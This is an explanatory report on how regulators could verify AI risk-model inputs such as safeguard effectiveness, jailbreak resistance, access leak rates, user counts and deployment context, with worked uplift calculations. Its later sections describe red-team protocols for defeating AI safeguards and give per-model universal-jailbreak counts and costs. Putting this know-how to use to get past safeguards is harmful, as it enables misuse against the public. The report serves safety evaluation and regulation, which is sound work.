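# Verifying the inputs to AI risk models other than capability scores: safeguards, access, user numbers and deployment

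## Which inputs a risk model needs besides capability scores

An AI risk model estimates how much harm an AI system is likely to cause. It uses facts about the system and the people around it to calculate the probability of harm, the size of the harm, or an expected loss that combines the two. The method came from engineering. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) split a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and used these to calculate the probability of the accident. For AI, the discussion centres on people misusing systems for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and on systems that escape human control.

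Developers and regulators measure capability scores more than any other input. A capability score is the result of a test of what a model can do, such as the share of hacking exercises it completes. Testers usually run these tests with the model's safeguards off. Safeguards are measures that stop or discourage misuse, such as banning accounts or training the model to refuse harmful requests. Another safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The model without its safeguards, which answers all requests, is called the pre-mitigation model.

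Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 exercises in a hacking test. The first runs behind a classifier that screens requests, and its developer sells access only to 400 security firms whose identity it has checked. The developer of the second lets anyone with an email address use it and screens nothing. A criminal who wants help from the first model has to pass himself off as a security firm and then get his request past the classifier, while with the second he only has to type the question. The second model is plainly more dangerous despite the identical scores, and it could remain so even if it solved only 40 exercises.

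Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm also depends on who attacks and how well the targets defend themselves. Risk models usually try to estimate uplift, the increase in risk caused by an AI system compared with a world without it. Estimating uplift requires non-capability inputs as well as capability scores, meaning any values that do not describe what the AI system can do.

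### A risk model that the regulator owns

At present each company judges its own risk by its own method. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. The median score was 18% and the best 34%. All twelve scored below 25% on the question of how much risk they will accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Several companies measure their risk against that of their competitors, so standards could slip across the industry at once. The vague wording is in the policies themselves, but the scores deserve some caution because the team works at SaferAI, a Paris organization that builds risk models, and adapted its criteria from an earlier proposal by some of the same people.

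A standardized risk model would replace these private judgements with a single calculation of risk from the inputs, which a regulator would own and apply to every developer in the same way. Other industries have worked this way for years. For example, the Federal Reserve (2026) ran its annual stress test on 32 banks, using models that it develops or selects itself and the same scenario for every bank, a severe global recession. The banks supply the data, mostly through reports they must already submit to their regulator.

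Nuclear power offers a closer parallel, because plant operators keep their own risk models and the NRC keeps a second, standardized set. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Atomic Speedometers* compares the operator's model to a car's speedometer and the NRC's to a police radar gun. According to the NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013), about 80% of its estimates of how often a reactor core would be damaged fell within a factor of two of the operators' own. Most of the remaining differences came from inputs, because operators used performance data from their own plant and the NRC used an industry average. In a few cases, modelling assumptions made a large difference.

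No regulator is known to run a model of this kind for AI as of early October 2026. The AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, is developing the closest thing to one. It put out a €9.08 million tender in six lots, five of which cover specific risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organization, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and spend three years producing risk models, scenarios and thresholds with the Office. Britain has gone less far. Its AI Security Institute, a government research body, assesses risk by its own methods, and the government hired SaferAI for £63,542.92 to review them, according to Find Tender's *Justification*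 (2025), a procurement notice.

Part of the reason for the slow start is that experts have not agreed on a method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose systems. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it, and Jackson and colleagues, who reported on a workshop of 22 experts in September 2026, found no consensus on what it would be. Participants also leaned towards comparing the results of several models with different assumptions rather than relying on a single unified model. This is a real objection to one official formula, but a weaker objection to a regulator that maintains several formulas and applies them all to every developer. Whichever formulas are adopted, someone will still have to find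 out how many people use the system and how well its safeguards hold.

### What the Oxford convening recommended

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest discussion of who should supply those facts. It reports the results of a meeting on risk tiers that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with people from government, industry, academia and civil society. Risk tiers are categories of expected harm that fix in advance what a developer must do when its system falls into one of them.

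Caputo and colleagues expect capability tests to remain the baseline because these tests identify what a model can do beyond existing systems. But they note that the tests can miss a system with uneven abilities, leave out what happens if safeguards fail, and give only a lower bound on what the system can do. They therefore recommend also estimating how likely malicious actors are to steal a model or defeat its safeguards, and what they would then do with it. This means a model's tier can change even if the model stays the same. If someone finds a new way around the safeguards, or a skilled hostile group appears, the developer and the regulator should reassess the released system.

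The memo leaves capability tests to companies and the assessment of wider threats to public bodies. For example, governments are better suited than AI laboratories to surveying malicious groups. Government institutes and companies would then have to share information, under rules that prevent the companies from capturing the institutes. The memo also calls for reporting or outside audits to confirm that a company's safeguards reduce risk as much as the company claims. It records agreement that the current mix of work by companies, governments and third parties is probably not the right one.

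That covers the AI model and the attacker. A risk model also needs inputs that connect the two, such as the number of users and the tools the AI model can reach. The developer holds much of this information, and outsiders cannot observe it. Some participants at the 2026 workshop wanted developers to build the baseline risk models too, with outsiders free to challenge them using independent information. A regulator-owned risk model reverses these roles, but the regulator still needs much of the data from the developer. SaferAI staff helped write both the Oxford memo and the workshop report, so the two are not fully independent sources where they agree.

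### The five inputs

Five non-capability inputs matter most.

Safeguard effectiveness is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop in ordinary use. If people send a model 1,000 requests for help with a nerve agent and it answers 20 of them, its safeguards are 98% effective.

That figure describes people who simply ask, so it doesn't measure jailbreak resistance, which is how well the safeguards hold up against people who keep trying. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Developers look for jailbreaks with a red team, people they hire or invite to try to defeat the safeguards. One common measure is evasion time, the working time an attacker must spend to get past the safeguards. Two models might both stop 98% of plain requests, even though one can be jailbroken with a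 paragraph copied from an internet forum and the other takes a skilled team three weeks.

Access restrictions are the rules on who may use a model. A developer might offer a biology model only to laboratories that have proved their identity. A risk model needs the leak rate of these restrictions, which is the share of people meant to be kept out who get access anyway, perhaps through a stolen password. Current rules mostly concern capability. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and companies tie their own precautions to capability thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that these rules prescribe what developers must do as capability rises but hardly cover who may obtain the capability. The gap is real, although the paper also uses it to argue for its own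 scheme.

A risk model needs user counts because a larger user base is likely to include more people who intend harm. If one user in a million wants to build a weapon, an AI model with two million users has two such people and one with 500 million has 500. The European Commission (2025) has published an external report on a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

Deployment context means the product a model runs in, the tools and data it can reach, whether its use is internal or public, and who builds on it. The same model might answer questions in a chat window on a shop's website or run inside a bank with access to email, payments and a command line. Someone who manipulates the model gets a bad answer on the shop's website but can make it move money at the bank.

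The five inputs are not independent. Jackson and colleagues note that a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that may be correlated, and that most current models assume independence with little justification. For example, a developer that opens access gains users, including more people looking for jailbreaks, so the evasion time that a red team measured before the launch may no longer hold.

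### Three ways to check a value

An independent measurement comes from an outsider's own test and does not rely on the developer's records. A tester might open ordinary accounts, send harmful requests and count how many the system answers. The result shows how the system treated those accounts on those days. Anyone relying on it must trust the tester's skill and honesty, and assume that the developer did not recognize the test accounts and give them special treatment. In the nuclear case, the NRC sponsors its own studies of the reliability of pumps, valves and human operators, partly to independently check the figures that plants use.

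In an audit, an outsider examines the developer's records, such as logs, customer files and internal test reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing for advanced AI as rigorous third-party evaluation of developers against relevant standards and verification of their safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". How much access an auditor gets depends on law and contract. An audit shows whether the company's claims agree with its records, so anyone relying on it must trust the auditor and trust that the company kept complete records. Participants at the 2026 workshop added that no organization should sell services to a developer and later audit it, a condition familiar from financial auditing.

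Attestation replaces an outsider's inspection with a formal statement, and it takes two very different forms. One is a signed declaration, in which a named, responsible person states that a claim is true and accepts liability for it, with penalties if it is false. Relying on a declaration requires trusting that the signer knows the facts, and that the regulator could discover a lie and would punish it. Without the threat of punishment, the signature adds little assurance.

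Hardware attestation is a cryptographic way for an outsider to check which software a chip is running. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and the outsider compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. A match shows that the approved software was on that chip at that time, but not whether the software works well or what runs on the company's other chips. The outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever approved the software.

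### Four tests of a usable input

Even an accurate input can be useless to a regulator if developers define it differently, so a standardized calculation first needs common definitions. "Users" might mean registered accounts, people active in the past month, or paying companies, one of which may serve a million customers of its own. Participants at the 2026 workshop complained of the same problem with test results, which are hard to compare because they lack a standard reporting template. For reactors, the NRC uses a standard approach to input data, which analysts may adjust for a particular plant when necessary.

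The value should also be repeatable, so that a second team with the same instructions would get roughly the same figure. The time a red team takes to evade safeguards is hard to repeat if it depends on one brilliant member.

An input should be hard to game, so that a developer cannot improve the number without improving what it measures. If a regulator counts registered accounts, a company can quickly shrink its user count by letting people in without registration, which increases the real risk. This requirement conflicts with the previous two. A fixed public set of harmful requests is uniform and easy to repeat, but a developer can train its classifier on exactly those requests. According to AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a copy of the tender notice, the EU's contractors are to build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. Keeping the tools private makes gaming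 harder but leaves fewer people able to repeat the test.

Finally, the value should be current. The Federal Reserve examines each bank every one or two years, which may be often enough for a balance sheet, but a jailbreak can spread in an afternoon. Workshop participants generally favoured updating whenever the evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, rather than only on fixed dates.

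For the five inputs, the three ways of checking would look like this in practice:

| Input | Independent measurement | Audit of the developer's records | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard effectiveness | Outsiders send harmful requests and count the answers | Auditors read classifier logs and internal test results | An officer signs that the safeguards are on; a chip reports which classifier it is running |
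| Jailbreak resistance | An outside red team records its evasion time | Auditors read the reports of the developer's own red teams | An officer signs that the company has disclosed every universal jailbreak it knows of |
| Access restrictions | Testers without permission try to get in, which gives a leak rate | Auditors sample customer files for proof of identity checks | An officer signs a list of who has access |
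| User counts | Researchers estimate use from surveys or web traffic | Auditors count accounts and requests in the company's database | An officer signs the monthly figure |
| Deployment context | Testers try out public products and note which tools they can reach | Auditors read the inventory of products, internal uses and business customers | An officer signs a list of deployments; a chip reports which software it is running |

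## How these inputs change the estimated risk

A regulator needs a formula to turn an evasion time or a leak rate into a change in expected harm. The most detailed published formula for safeguards is in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system poses less risk than some limit, and the paper sketches one that a developer might write for an AI assistant that can help people cause large-scale harm. Three of the paper's six authors work at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a short summary for general readers, the formula supplies the missing link between red-team results and overall estimates of risk. The paper is aimed at developers, but a regulator could do the same calculation for every company.

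### The uplift model

The model covers one type of attacker and one route to harm. The attacker is a novice with little experience in the field and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Everything else affects the estimated risk through the time an attack takes. AI saves the novice time, and a novice who runs out of patience gives up. Safeguards reduce risk only by using up hours the novice would otherwise spend on the attack.

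The calculation needs seven inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts a year | Experts on the threat |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| *f*(*t*) | How attackers differ in the time *t* they will invest | Experts on the threat |
| *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no AI assistant | Experts on the threat |
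| *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with the pre-mitigation model | Experts, using capability test results |
| *Q* | Harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the pre-mitigation model | Experts, using capability test results |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time it takes to get *r* harmful requests past the safeguards | Red-team tests |

Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

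*U* = *R*<sub>post</sub> − *R*<sub>none</sub>

Each of those two risks is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

*R*<sub>none</sub> = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*<sub>post</sub> = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral weights the chance of success at each length of time by the share of attackers who invest that long. At least one copy of the paper has *p*<sub>pre</sub> in the formula for *R*<sub>none</sub>. That must be a slip, because the paper defines *p*<sub>none</sub> for this case, and using *p*<sub>pre</sub> would make any model with working safeguards appear to reduce risk below the level of a world without AI.

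Nobody measures *p*<sub>post</sub>, the chance of success against the safeguarded model, directly. Clymer and colleagues derive it by delaying the pre-mitigation curve:

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker who makes two requests a day needs ten days to make 20 requests. If getting those 20 past the safeguards takes another five days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 15 that a user of the unsafeguarded model has on day 10. *E*(*r*) is a single delay at the start if one universal jailbreak works for every request, but it grows with each request if each needs its own jailbreak. Account bans add the hours a banned attacker needs to open a new account.

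So safeguard effectiveness, the first of the five inputs, is not a separate term in this formula. A classifier that stops 98% of plain harmful requests reduces the estimate only if it also slows down a persistent attacker.

### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model:

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm by this route only if they spend at least two weeks on it.
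2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and attempts are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to the unsafeguarded model, and simply spend more time on evasion.
6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from more.

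The paper acknowledges that some of these assumptions are false, but argues that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values so that any error overstates the risk. This is harder for some assumptions than for others. A universal jailbreak posted online helps many attackers at once, so their attempts are no longer independent. The fourth assumption leaves out the possibility that an assistant persuades more people to try, or lets them do more damage when they succeed. The first assumption restricts the risk model to slow projects, and the paper leaves harms that take only a few requests or a few days as an open problem.

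They also call their work "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution when a safety case depends heavily on the model's details. They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. Choosing the most pessimistic value for every parameter can also cause repeated false alarms, which burden companies needlessly and may lead people to stop believing the calculation.

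### Cyber models that let AI change every factor

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made nearly the opposite choice. Clymer and colleagues hold attempts and damage fixed and model the safeguards in detail. The cyber team, led from SaferAI, let AI change every factor and left safeguards out. Their basic formula has four factors:

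expected damage a year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker a year × probability of success × damage per success

They built nine such models, covering attacks that range from phishing by amateurs to ransomware, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. In each model, the probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of the individual steps, because the attacker has to complete every step, such as gaining entry and then moving across the network. Five steps that each succeed 80% of the time give an overall chance of about 33%.

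The team based the values for the baseline without AI on incident statistics and case studies from police, government agencies and security companies, and a specialist reviewed each model. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in two rounds with a discussion in between, but only for ransomware attacks on small firms. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

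The only test results used were the best scores at the time on two hacking benchmarks, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Human or simulated experts then judged how an AI system with those scores would affect the number of attackers, their success and the damage. No test measured any of the four factors directly.

Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms, where the simulated experts thought current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off its high values and lowered the average, so the two decreases may be partly an artefact of the method. None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios. The largest contributor in one could hardly matter in another, and attempts per attacker were never the largest.

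The simulated experts are the weakest part of this result. In the one scenario that both they and human experts estimated, their probabilities were on average within 6% of the human figures, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The test scores are also out of date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) excluded Cybench from its own model because top systems already scored about 93% on it. Risk estimates from the 2025 models were significantly higher with full marks on both benchmarks than with the scores of the time.

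The cyber models assume that attackers have full use of what the AI system can do. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but they left it out, in effect setting it to 100% for every company, because people could still jailbreak even the most advanced models. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a reason to include it. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed greatly between companies and between types of harm, with some defences hardened and others quick and cheap to break. A single value for every company would overstate the risk from some developers and, once jailbreaks become rarer, be wrong for most of them.

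### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose novices make 200 attempts a year at some large-scale attack. 60% of attempts stop after 50 hours (a little over two weeks at three hours a day), 30% after 200 hours, and the last 10% after 800. Each attacker needs to get past the safeguards only once, with a universal jailbreak, and spends the remaining time on the attack.

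| | 120 attackers, 50 hours | 60 attackers, 200 hours | 20 attackers, 800 hours | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.26 | – |
| No safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 3.32 | 3.06 |
| Evasion takes 150 hours | 0 | 0.1% | 8% | 1.66 | 1.40 |
| Evasion takes 10 hours | 0.08% | 1.9% | 9.9% | 3.22 | 2.96 |

The 1.66 expected successes are the sum over three groups of attackers. The 120 who stop at 50 hours contribute nothing because they run out of time before they find a jailbreak. The 60 who invest 200 hours have 50 left after finding one, which gives each a 0.1% chance of success with the unsafeguarded model, or 0.06 expected successes across the group. The 20 most patient attackers have 650 hours left, which gives each an 8% chance, or 1.6 expected successes. Multiplying the totals by the damage per success would give the expected damage.

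Safeguards that take attackers 150 hours to bypass therefore halve the number of successes, while safeguards that take 10 hours prevent only about 3% of them. At 150 hours, all the remaining uplift comes from the 20 most patient attackers, and the other 180 do no better than they would without AI.

The table also shows a gap in the formula. With an evasion time of 190 hours, the middle group would have only ten hours left, and the delayed curve would give them a lower chance of success than the 0.1% they have without AI. An attacker who expected that would work without the assistant. A regulator would have to account for this in the calculation, for example by never letting the chance of success fall below the no-AI value.

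The calculation also treats each AI system as if it were the only one. *AI Security Leaderboard* raises the possibility that attackers blocked by one model will switch to another. If a rival system is just as capable and takes ten hours to jailbreak, a sensible attacker will use that one, and about 3.22 attacks a year will succeed however good the first company's safeguards are. A developer assessing only its own product could easily miss this, but a regulator with comparable figures for the whole market could calculate it.

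If someone publishes a jailbreak after release that works immediately for everybody, the uplift in the example rises from 1.40 towards 3.06, but only gradually, because attackers still need weeks or months for the rest of the work. Clymer and colleagues simulated this case by letting all safeguards fail on a chosen day. With their illustrative settings, the estimated risk took three months to pass the limit, so a developer that had promised to react within one month would be in time. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number of attempts, but news of it could well attract more people, which would shorten the three months.

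### Adding access, users and deployment

The uplift model has no separate term for access rules, but one is easy to add. Suppose the developer sells the assistant only to customers it has checked, and 10% of would-be attackers get access anyway. The rest work without AI and succeed at the no-AI rate. Only the attackers with access contribute uplift, so the uplift falls from 1.40 to 0.14. If 30% get access, it falls to 0.42.

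Anterola and colleagues use the same kind of multiplier for cyber attacks. They calculate the extra harm from AI when anyone can use a model through a public interface, then multiply that harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access and less than 1 for restricted access. It can exceed 1 when a developer publishes the model's weights, the files that make up the model, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

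One estimate is that an AI system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, would cause $67.9 billion of extra damage a year under public access. To bring that below $1 billion, a benchmark taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in Californian and New York law, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level. If a 10% leak rate cut exposure to 10% of the public level, the extra damage would still be about $6.8 billion a year.

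These dollar amounts are much less certain than they look. The baseline for global cybercrime, $500 billion a year, has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the exposure factors are their own guesses. The legal benchmark applies to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small ones. The paper therefore makes a strong claim only about public access, where the estimate stays above $1 billion across the whole range of baselines. Whether restricted access is enough depends on figures that only audits could supply, such as how often identity checks pass the wrong person and how often criminals take over real customers' accounts.

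User numbers would affect the estimate through *a*, the number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues leave *a* to expert judgement, so they don't address how closely it follows user numbers. The link may be weak, since a determined attacker is likely to look for the most useful system rather than the most popular one. Deployment context would change several terms at once. For example, an assistant that can run code or order supplies might increase both the chance of success in a given time and the damage.

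### Which errors matter most

In the example with an evasion time of 150 hours and a leak rate of 10%, the estimated uplift is 0.14 successes a year. The table shows what the uplift would be if one of the inputs were wrong.

| What is really the case | Uplift | Compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion takes 10 hours, not 150 | 0.30 | 2.1 times |
| The leak rate is 30%, not 10% | 0.42 | 3 times |
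| Both of these | 0.89 | 6.3 times |
| There are 400 attempts a year, not 200 | 0.28 | 2 times |
| 20% of attackers invest 800 hours, not 10% (and 20% invest 200 hours) | 0.28 | 2 times |
| The most patient attackers have a 2% chance without AI, not 1% | 0.12 | 0.9 times |

An error in the leak rate changes the estimated risk in proportion, whatever the other inputs are. The average leak rate can also mislead, because it doesn't show which attackers get in. A rate of 10% means that 20 of the 200 attackers reach the model. If those are the 20 most patient, who are probably also the best at forging a customer's identity, the uplift is 1.40, the same as with no access rules, rather than 0.14. A regulator would want the leak rate for determined intruders, which could be far higher than the rate for people who try a false name once.

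How much an error in evasion time changes the estimated risk depends on how patient attackers are. If the chance of success rises linearly between the figures in the example, doubling the evasion time from 150 to 300 hours lowers the uplift before access rules only from 1.40 to 1.00. From about 680 hours on, the uplift is zero, because even the most patient attackers would do no better than without AI. An error is therefore most serious when a developer wrongly claims that its safeguards outlast every attacker. If the developer claims 700 hours and the true figure is 150, the estimated uplift is zero when it should be 1.40.

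Expert estimates may well be further off than either of these. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. There is no record of past events to check this kind of fivefold increase against.

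Better experiments improve risk estimates less than one might hope. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that after forecasters saw the results of a randomized trial of AI assistance in laboratory work, most slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large outbreak, and the group's estimates moved closer together. The forecasters also thought the likelihood of an outbreak would only double if a future trial found that AI increased laboratory success fivefold. Those with a strong general forecasting record had predicted the trial's results more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts, which is a reason not to take these inputs from subject specialists alone.

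Auditing a developer would not improve estimates of values such as how many people want to build a weapon, since the developer doesn't know them either. The regulator can choose one figure for attempts and one for damage per success and use them for every company, much as the NRC uses industry averages for reactor parts. If the figures are wrong, every estimate is wrong by the same proportion and the ranking of companies stays the same, except where a company's user numbers or deployments change the number of attempts or the damage. Attackers' patience interacts with evasion time, so a different assumption about patience can change how much one company's safeguards appear to reduce risk relative to another's. The regulator should therefore run the calculation with several values for patience.

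Leak rates and evasion times vary by company, and each company gains from a flattering figure. They are also the inputs that outsiders can test. Checks should start with the leak rate where a developer relies on restricted access, and with the evasion time where anyone can sign up.

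## Measuring how much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

Evasion times come from red-team experiments. Clymer and colleagues describe one such experiment in detail, and an outsider working for a regulator could run nearly all of it.

### The protocol

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests, which should cover the help an attacker would want at every stage of the route to harm. If too many of the requests are easy, the red team finishes early and the safeguards look weaker than they are. For harms with too many routes for one set to cover, such as malicious software, Clymer and colleagues suggest tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work, because people who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest. The experts can also replace dangerous questions with harmless ones, though red teamers might then find the answers online.

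The red team then tries to get the requests answered. Its members may word them however they like, take them in any order and piece an answer together from several conversations. They may also use whatever a real attacker could, including other AI systems, a cash budget and jailbreaks sold on black markets. Real attackers need particular answers in a particular order, so the test tends to overstate the risk.

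A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the pre-mitigation model's answer). The red teamer sees the score, can try again after five minutes, and moves on once the score is high enough. A more realistic version would add hours for each wrong submission, because a real attacker who follows bad advice loses time. That works only if red teamers don't already know the answers, which becomes less likely each time they see the same requests.

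The result is a curve for each red teamer, showing how many requests that person had answered after each hour of work. Suppose one system has a universal jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find, after which each request takes ten minutes, while a second system has no universal jailbreak and each request takes three hours. An attacker who needs five answers would spend about 41 hours on the first system and 15 on the second. One who needs 50 answers would spend about 48 hours on the first and 150 on the second. A single evasion time for each system would not capture this difference, so the uplift model uses the whole curve, *E*(*r*).

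The tester combines the individual curves into one distribution and extends it beyond the hours tested. The fastest red teamer deserves more attention than the average one, because a jailbreak that one person publishes helps everybody. The organizers tell red teamers when they would have been banned and add the hours they would have lost, as measured in a separate test. They don't ban the accounts because that would interrupt the search and make the results erratic.

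| What the test needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Threat experts whom the regulator hires and who keep the set private |
| The safeguarded system | The developer, in the form that customers get |
| Answers from the pre-mitigation model | The developer, since nobody else has that model |
| The red team and its pay | The regulator or its contractor |
| Grading | The contractor, with people checking a sample of the scores |
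| Hours worked | The red teamers' own logs, which the developer's request logs can confirm |

The pre-mitigation answers are the hardest item for an outsider to get. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI instead collected answers from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly available model, and turned them into a checklist of the harmful details a useful answer would contain. For UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers compared answers with those of a similarly capable model that has no safeguards. Both substitutes let an outsider grade answers without the developer's help, but a checklist drawn from one model could miss a useful answer that another model reaches differently.

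### What testers have found

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It ran 1,000 attacks that software assembled at random from known techniques and 500 that one experienced red-teamer built by hand. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests about one kind of threat.

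| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price. The costs also depend heavily on the formula. For Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards, dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found gives $24. Allowing for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works gives $206, and an attacker who skips the cheap first round of screening would pay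 $954. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried, but a standardized risk model needs the amount as well as the ranking, so the regulator would have to choose one formula.

The automated graders are another source of error. FAR.AI compared their verdicts with human judgements on 600 answers and found that the graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of real successes and 33% of those in biology. If the misses fell evenly across all attacks, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. This may partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four models, but it can't be the whole explanation, because expert attacks on an older model, Grok 4.3, produced ten. FAR.AI argues that the errors don't affect comparisons between models. That is plausible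 for the large gaps in the table, but random search may still have produced universal biology jailbreaks that the graders missed.

UK AISI measures working time instead of money. Its figures cover models released up to October 2025, and it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. In one comparison, its experts attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found.

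This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it comes from only two systems, which UK AISI doesn't name. The testers were also experts, and UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer. It cautions that an answer may be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. But in the worked example of 200 novices, an evasion time of ten hours prevented only about 3% of successful attacks. If a novice could buy or copy the experts' jailbreak, even the better of these two systems would hardly reduce the risk.

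Results for one topic don't carry over to another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave evasion times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and rated models with published weights 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies works at UK AISI, so this does not independently confirm its report. The explanation given is that companies build some monitors for biology alone, and that topics with few legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying customers. A regulator would therefore need a separate evasion time for each kind of harm in its risk model.

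A regulator also cannot infer safeguard strength from a capability score. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The correlation was very weak (*R*² = 0.097), with GPQA scores accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The competition tested AI agents on a range of harmful tasks, so the figure might differ for weapons questions, but UK AISI's own tests also suggest that capability is a poor guide to safeguard strength. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work a company puts into them.

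FAR.AI's failure to break two models is compatible with UK AISI's record of breaking every system it tested. FAR.AI used only attacks written in advance. It left out methods that adapt to a system's responses, which it says can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards but cost much more to run. UK AISI's experts could keep adjusting their attacks, and they tested earlier models.

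### Why a block rate is a weaker input

A block rate is the share of prompts on a fixed list that a system refuses to answer. It is popular because it is easy to measure and a tester can repeat it after every update. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, in cyber or any other area. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI was describing the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI tested the model together with the classifiers around it. The prompt lists also differ. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor but does not give the hours an attacker would need.

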